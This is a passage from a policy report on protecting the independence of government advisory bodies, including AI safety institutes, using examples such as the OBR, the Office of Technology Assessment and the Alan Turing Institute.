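The chancellor sets the date of the forecast, normally with at least ten weeks' notice. The OBR produces a forecast without any new measures and sends it to the Treasury in confidence. Officials then propose taxes and spending and estimate what each measure will cost, and the OBR accepts or challenges those estimates. It then adds the measures' effects to its forecast and publishes the result on the day of the Budget. The chancellor therefore sees draft findings for weeks and cannot alter the figures directly, but can adjust policy until the final forecast just meets the government's targets. Ministers have to see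 the drafts because the forecast includes their decisions.

#### September 2022

The requirement for an official forecast applied to Budgets, which left a gap that Kwasi Kwarteng used after becoming chancellor in September 2022. The OBR gave him a draft forecast on his first day, 6 September, and offered to update it in time for his planned announcement, but he did not ask for the update. On 23 September he announced about £45 billion a year in tax cuts with no official forecast of their effects. The government called the announcement a "Growth Plan" and did not treat it as a Budget.

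The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job after three weeks, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation soon afterwards. Investors were reacting to the size of the tax cuts as well as the missing forecast, and Bank of England research later attributed at least half the fall in bond prices to forced sales by pension funds. A critical forecast might have upset the markets too, but the lack of one gave investors a reason to suspect that the figures were bad. It hurt the government more than withholding findings would hurt a ministry whose decisions investors don't trade on.

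#### The law of 2024

The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 closes most of this gap. Before the government announces measures costing at least 1 per cent of national income in any year, it must ask the OBR for an assessment. If it does not ask, the OBR must produce one as soon as it can and tell the Treasury Committee. Britain's national income is about £3 trillion, so the threshold is roughly £30 billion, which Kwarteng's plan would easily have exceeded. The Act does not cover a plan costing £25 billion, and it exempts temporary measures in an emergency.

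The power to start work without an invitation is the most useful part of the act for other advisory bodies. An AI institute with that power could assess a model before a minister approved it for use across public services, even if the minister did not want to know the result. The institute would also need a right of access to the model, which Britain's institute lacks.

The OBR has strong protection, but its forecasts have still been inaccurate. Through most of the 2010s, it expected British productivity to recover much sooner than it did. Independence also does not shield the office's leaders from blame. Its chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after the office accidentally published its forecast online before the chancellor had delivered the Budget. A few days before he resigned, the office had disclosed the successive forecasts it gave the Treasury that autumn, and critics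 used them to check the chancellor's public statements.

### Are independent forecasts less biased?

Budget forecasts are a good test of these rules because they can later be checked against actual results. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they looked.

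| Years ahead | Average excess in the forecast budget balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of national income |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

For an economy of £3 trillion, the three-year error is £45 billion. Forecasts were more optimistic during booms, when governments assumed the growth would last, and in euro countries, which had agreed to limits on their deficits. A government can meet such a limit on paper by forecasting more growth instead of cutting spending.

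Frankel found that Chile had avoided this bias. Since the early 2000s, panels of outside experts had estimated the country's normal level of output and the long-run price of copper, its main export, and the government had to use their figures in its budget. Chile then saved money during the copper boom of the mid-2000s and spent it in the recession that followed. This evidence comes from only one country, and copper prices rose more than almost anybody expected, so any cautious forecast would have looked good in those years.

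Larger comparisons found similar results. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that governments already over the deficit limit made especially optimistic forecasts, and that the bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, used an International Monetary Fund data set and found that these councils were associated with more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and with better compliance with budget rules.

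These are correlations, and governments mostly choose whether to create a council. Suppose that ten careful governments overestimate their budget balances by 0.5 per cent of national income, and ten careless ones by 2 per cent. Eight of the careful governments and two of the careless ones set up a council that has no effect. The average overestimate is then 0.8 per cent in the countries with a council and 1.7 per cent in the others, so the councils appear to have halved it.

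Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same country before and after it creates a council, but countries often do so after a crisis, when the economy is changing in other ways. Britain, for example, set up the OBR just after the worst recession in decades. A rule imposed from outside gives a fairer test because it also covers governments that might not have volunteered. Since 2013, European law has required euro countries to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. But each country still decides how much money and freedom its council gets.

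Hungary's parliament passed a law creating a Fiscal Council in late 2008. After the council criticised a new government's budget plans in late 2010, the governing majority cut the council's funding so severely that it lost its staff. A study that counts countries with a council would have to decide whether to keep counting Hungary.

On balance, the evidence suggests that taking responsibility for forecasts away from ministers has a moderate benefit, though no estimate of its size deserves much confidence. The lesson applies imperfectly to AI testing. A budget forecast proves right or wrong within a few years, and a wrong one hurts its author's reputation, but a reassuring report on an AI model may never face such a clear test.

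### Proposals for the American AI centre

Several bills in Congress would give the American testing centre a firmer position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would establish it in law and authorise $20 million. According to Transformer, some members wanted much more, but a procedural rule limited them to the appropriations committee's ceiling. The bill also provides for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

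The draft Great American AI Act would go further by giving the centre $100 million, moving it from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department, and having it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. But the draft would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It stalled mainly over its restrictions on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for AI safety so far but thought those restrictions made it worse than nothing as written.

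Its sponsors turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By early December the FRONTIER Act had a revised version and two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

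Protecting government scientists' findings is a different aim, and these accounts contain little about it. The table shows their coverage of the three protections that would matter most.

| Proposal | Secure tenure for the director | Secure budget | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | None reported | Up to $20 million authorised | None reported |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | None reported; the Commerce Secretary appoints | $100 million authorised | None reported |
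| SAFE AI Act (draft) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Authorising money only permits spending, and Congress still has to provide the money each year. Even with the $100 million, the centre would still face the risk of annual cuts unless Congress funded it for several years at a time.

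Transformer argued that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from politics and make it harder to abolish. A law would help protect the centre itself, but legal status did not save Britain's drugs adviser, the members of the American vaccine committee or the commissioner of labor statistics from dismissal. A fixed term for the director, with removal only for misconduct, would address this better. It might not hold up in the United States, where the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal by the president since 2020. A right to publish would be more robust because it would protect findings whoever was in charge. Congress could, for example, require the centre to send it every completed assessment within a set time, with any secret parts in a separate annex.

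The SAFE AI Act would give the centre the most power and could therefore expose it to the most pressure. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The centre could limit how fast a company's models grew in ability, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. A company now loses little if the centre reports a flaw, but under this bill the same report could cost it billions of dollars, giving it a strong reason to lobby the Secretary, who also heads the centre's host department. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", which concerns the treatment of companies, but scientists whose findings can stop a product need at least as much protection.

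The other two bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. This would spare the government's scientists some of that pressure but could shift it to the private testers. If companies can choose their own testers, strict testers could lose customers to lenient ones.

Moving the centre to another department would replace one conflict of interest with another. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered the Departments of Energy, War and State because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth. But the War Department buys AI for military use, and the State Department might prefer findings that help it in negotiations.

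None of these changes is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Universities and research agencies as hosts

Some governments have placed their AI institutes outside the ministry. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million from the government's media regulator and research foundation. South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body, and appointed Kim Myung-joo, a university professor, to lead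 it.

University researchers expect to publish, and their careers depend on it. A minister who wants to suppress a paper has to deal with the university's managers and with authors who can complain to colleagues abroad. That gives university researchers an advantage over staff in an office who need clearance to publish. A research agency protects its scientists less than a university does, but it still puts a layer of management between them and the minister.

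However, the ministry can still write the questions into the contract and decline to renew it. The survey of British academics found that reports were more favourable when the department wrote the questions. A university may also want research money from the AI companies whose models its staff test. And an institute outside government is further from the decisions. Officials may be slower to share secret intelligence with a campus laboratory, and its director is less likely than Jade Leung was to be in the room with the prime minister.

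There is too little evidence to say which kind of host works better. The Singaporean and Korean institutes are young, and no public dispute has shown what would happen if one reached a conclusion its government strongly disliked. The OBR depends on the Treasury for money and information but still publishes forecasts that embarrass chancellors, which suggests that the details of the rules matter more than where a body is housed.

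### The rules and the five powers

The table shows how far each rule denies ministers a power. "Partly" marks rules that only limit a power or that governments have found ways around.

| Rule | Questions | People | Money | Text | Publication | AI bodies with a similar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch law on RIVM | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | EU panel |
| Dutch planning-bureau directives | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | None |
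| US open-committee law | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | US president's science council |
| British principles of 2010 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | None |
| Fixed release dates for statistics | No | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Duty to respond (Climate Change Committee) | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Law on the Office for Budget Responsibility | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | None |
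| University or research agency as host | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Singapore, South Korea |

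## What does independence cost?

Distance from government protects a body's findings, but it can leave the body with nobody who uses its work in time or defends its budget. Politicians closed the US Office of Technology Assessment and Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, although both had a good reputation for impartial work. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is legally outside government, but ministers still redirected its research.

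Suppose 100 government plans each contain a serious flaw, and scientists can find it in 80 of them. An in-house institute softens 20 of its 80 warnings under pressure, and ministers act on half of the other 60, so they fix 30 plans. An outside body states all 80 warnings plainly, but ministers act on only a quarter of them, so they fix 20. The in-house institute does more good in this case. If it softened 40 warnings, the two would do equally well. The comparison slightly understates the outside body's value, because Parliament and later governments may use warnings that today's ministers ignore.

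### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Congressional committees requested all its studies, and each report went to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. The full assessments went through peer review and set out several policy options without recommending one. The UN panel on AI also avoids recommendations.

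OTA learned this caution from experience. An early director, Russell Peterson, wanted the office to choose more of its own subjects. Congress disliked the direction he was taking, and he lasted less than a year, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). His successor, John Gibbons, kept the office out of controversy. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

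In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber attributed OTA's neutrality to the structure of Congress. An expert who works for one president has a reason to supply arguments that help him or her. OTA worked for many committees and for both parties, so it could lose one side's support by publishing a report that pleased the other.

The same neutrality may have made the office easy to close. Bimber wrote that its contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of Congress's other support agencies. Many members found its reports useful, but Congress could do its daily work without them.

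Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a budget of about $22 million and 190 employees, and produced around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Republican leaders argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could take over much of the work. The House voted for this transfer and for $15 million to fund it. In the Senate, an attempt to save OTA failed by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to abolish the office, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). It closed on 29 September 1995.

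Another possible explanation is that reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came too late, as critics complained. A full assessment could take more than a year, and a committee might have voted on its bill by then. OTA partly addressed this complaint with shorter papers and testimony. Lateness also results more from thoroughness than from independence.

Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames OTA's closure on "a political grudge". Some Republicans had resented OTA since the 1980s, when it questioned whether Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences would work. In this account, OTA's enemies thought it wasn't neutral enough, whereas in Bimber's it was too neutral to have champions. Both accounts can be right, because a few hostile members can close an office that nobody else badly needs.

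The case of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, supports that reading. Republicans had accused it of favouring Democrats, and Congress cut its budget by about a quarter over two years. The office survived because Congress could not easily do without its audits.

The Congressional Research Service never took over the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress began to build a replacement inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the early 2000s, but GAO did not create a dedicated science and technology team until 2019. A study for Congress that year did not consider reviving OTA because Congress had already put so much effort into the replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law but has no money or staff.

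### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution was further from politicians than OTA was. It was a standing committee of experts in science, law, economics and other fields, and it chose most of its own subjects. It produced 33 reports between 1970 and 2011, according to CSaP's *Knowledge, policy and expertise* (2015).

The main history of the commission is Owens (2015), *Knowledge, Policy, and Expertise*. Owens found that governments acted on some of its advice, used some strategically, absorbed some in diffuse ways and ignored the rest. Some advice took many years to have an effect. In 1976 the commission recommended that a single inspectorate control pollution of air, water and land, because a factory that cleans its chimney gases may put the waste in a river. The government did not reply until 1982, when it rejected the proposal.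 But it created a unified inspectorate in 1987, and Parliament passed a law on integrated control in 1990.

The government acted faster on other advice. The commission recommended a move to unleaded petrol in 1983, and the government accepted the recommendation on the day the report came out. In 2000 the commission called for a 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and the government adopted that goal in 2003.

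It is hard to say how much of this the commission caused. European law was also pushing Britain towards tighter pollution control in the 1980s, and campaigners had been fighting leaded petrol for years. Some of the proposals in the commission's 33 reports over four decades would probably have become policy anyway, and people remember the proposals that became policy better than the ones that were never adopted. But the 1976 report did give officials a worked-out plan to return to when they wanted one.

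Slow influence makes a body easy to abolish. When the coalition government looked for savings in 2010, closing the commission saved money immediately, while any loss would fall on later governments. Ministers argued that they could now get environmental advice from many other places, which was much truer than in 1970. The commission closed in 2011, during what *The Enigma of Expertise* (Fisher, 2016) calls the "Bonfire of the Quangos". Quangos are public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers.

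### Should advisers wait to be asked?

Congressional committees asked for OTA's reports, while the Royal Commission mostly volunteered its advice. Sarkki and colleagues call the choice between volunteered and requested advice the push-pull trade-off. Research that scientists choose themselves tends to help credibility, and research that governments request tends to help relevance. Both are among the three qualities that Cash and colleagues thought advice needs.

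Governments can easily ignore advice they did not request. One person who worked on the third Global Biodiversity Outlook said that governments could disregard it because "they did not ask for it" and had no influence over its content. Governments request the IPCC's reports and have to acknowledge them formally. Biodiversity assessments have moved toward this model, from a scientists' project in the 1990s to IPBES, which governments run.

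But a formal request usually brings tighter political control. Sarkki and colleagues also heard that some negotiators ignore a body with close political ties because they think it serves somebody's interests. A body that answers only officials' questions may also miss a problem that officials have not noticed. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, for example, helped create policymakers' interest in "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature.

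Sarkki and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the case. Scientists' own questions matter more when a problem is new, and officials' questions matter more once a government is working out the details of a policy. They recommend that advisers seek a mandate where people think science is irrelevant and stress their independence where people distrust it. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a small study of biodiversity bodies, and seven of the eight people interviewed were scientists. Most of those bodies were large assessments, and the study is less informative about advisers who deal directly with ministers, as an AI institute's director does.

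### The Alan Turing Institute

The government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and it added AI two years later. The institute is a charity with its own trustees, so it is formally more independent of ministers than the AI Security Institute. But most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Its core grant of £100 million over five years comes to £20 million a year, or about 44 per cent of that income.

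The grant gave the government influence even over how the Alan Turing Institute, a charity, ran itself. EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), a review for the research council that funds the institute, set conditions for the funding. The institute rewrote its constitutional documents to meet them.

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chairman, Douglas Gurr, asking for the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but said its "current reliance on public funding" meant that it had to deliver value for money (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He also wanted executives whose background suited the new focus, and promised to place more defence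 and security staff inside the institute.

Kyle said the institute should keep the funding it needed for its reforms, but that a review of its long-term funding could follow in 2026. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further investment would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He wanted more influence over the institute's work, but he also wanted it to depend less on government money.

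The Alan Turing Institute agreed in August to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). In September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced she was leaving. That autumn, Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that 78 research projects had closed, finished or moved elsewhere, and attributed the change to a letter from Peter Kyle.

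Not all of this resulted from Kyle's letter. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. In April 2025, three months before Kyle wrote, the chief scientist said that only 22 of 104 projects would continue. The institute was already shrinking and divided when Kyle put pressure on it, and his clearest effect was on which subjects it kept working on.

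#### The government's case

The government had a reasonable argument for redirecting the money. Britain had just promised its NATO allies to spend much more on defence and security, and a government review had called for the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Many British universities can study AI in health or the environment, but few can work with the intelligence agencies. Patrick Vallance, by then a minister, told the House of Lords that the institute needed to move from a broad portfolio to "a more focused model", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Some researchers and former employees had been harsher, saying the institute had little impact and had failed to prepare the government for major developments in AI.

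Taxpayers are entitled to have ministers decide what public research money is for, and none of these reports accuses Kyle of trying to change a finding. The objection is that some research may no longer be done. According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, managers allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in work on digital society and policy. Such work might show that a government AI system treats people unfairly, and if the institute stops doing it, there will be no finding for ministers to suppress.

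#### The position in 2026

In April 2026 the public funding agency UK Research and Innovation published the conclusions of its own review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The review found scientific excellence but judged value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also told the institute to reinstate outside scientific advice and scrutiny, which an independent research body would be expected to have already.

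George Williamson took over as chief executive in May. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

The change of subject seems incomplete. In November 2025 a minister still listed health and the environment alongside defence as the Alan Turing Institute's three main challenges. An October 2026 advertisement in the institute's *Vacancy Search Results* mentioned the environment, defence and fundamental AI research, but not health. Standard wording in a job advertisement is weak evidence of what an institute does, though the post itself, in "sovereign language modelling", fits Kyle's request well.

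### What closeness gives an AI institute

Closeness to government can bring money. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million in October 2026. That is more than the Turing's whole five-year core grant, though the difference may reflect ministers' worries about AI more than the institute's place in government. Closeness can also give an AI institute secret information, quick access to decision-makers and influence with companies, but an outside body could obtain some of each.

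#### Classified information

Secret information about real attacks can improve a test, but scientists do not have to be civil servants to see it. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is an outside lawyer with security clearance who reads secret material and reports on how the terrorism laws are working. The Alan Turing Institute has worked with the defence and security services for years while remaining a charity.

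A law could require the intelligence agencies to brief an outside AI institute on relevant threats. But officials would still decide who received clearance, and the institute could not publish secret material without their permission. An outside body that relied heavily on secret material would therefore lose some control over the text of its reports and their publication, two of the powers its independence was meant to protect.

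#### Access to decision-makers

Parliament could let an outside body write directly to the prime minister, as the British institute's directors do. It could also require ministers to respond to the body's advice, as it did with the Climate Change Committee's.

It would be much harder to legislate for informal contact between policymakers and advisers. Participants in Sarkki and colleagues' workshops said that policymakers need to know "who to call" for quick, reliable advice, and that depends on trust between particular people. It also helps advisers to know which decisions are coming, but ministers rarely tell outsiders in advance.

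#### Weight with companies

An AI company has good reasons to cooperate with an institute that advises the people who write its regulations. The institute may also know about threats to the company that the company cannot discover for itself. A body outside government has less to offer, but METR, a nonprofit, persuaded four large companies to let it examine their most capable internal models. Some companies may be more open with a body that has no duty to pass what it learns to a government.

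Such agreements last only as long as the companies want them to, and the British institute lost access for 17 days in September 2026 despite being part of the government. A legal right to test models would be more useful than closeness to ministers, and Parliament could give that right to an outside body as easily as to one inside government. A regulator or court would have to enforce the right, and it would be difficult to use against a company with no business in Britain.

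Access to companies is therefore the easiest of these advantages to secure by law, and a minister's attention is the hardest. Governments can help outside scientists get that attention by employing an adviser to bring their findings to ministers, as Vallance did for the academics on SAGE when he was chief scientific adviser. The adviser can then argue about policy in private while the scientists publish their findings. Jade Leung's two jobs did not allow this division of work.
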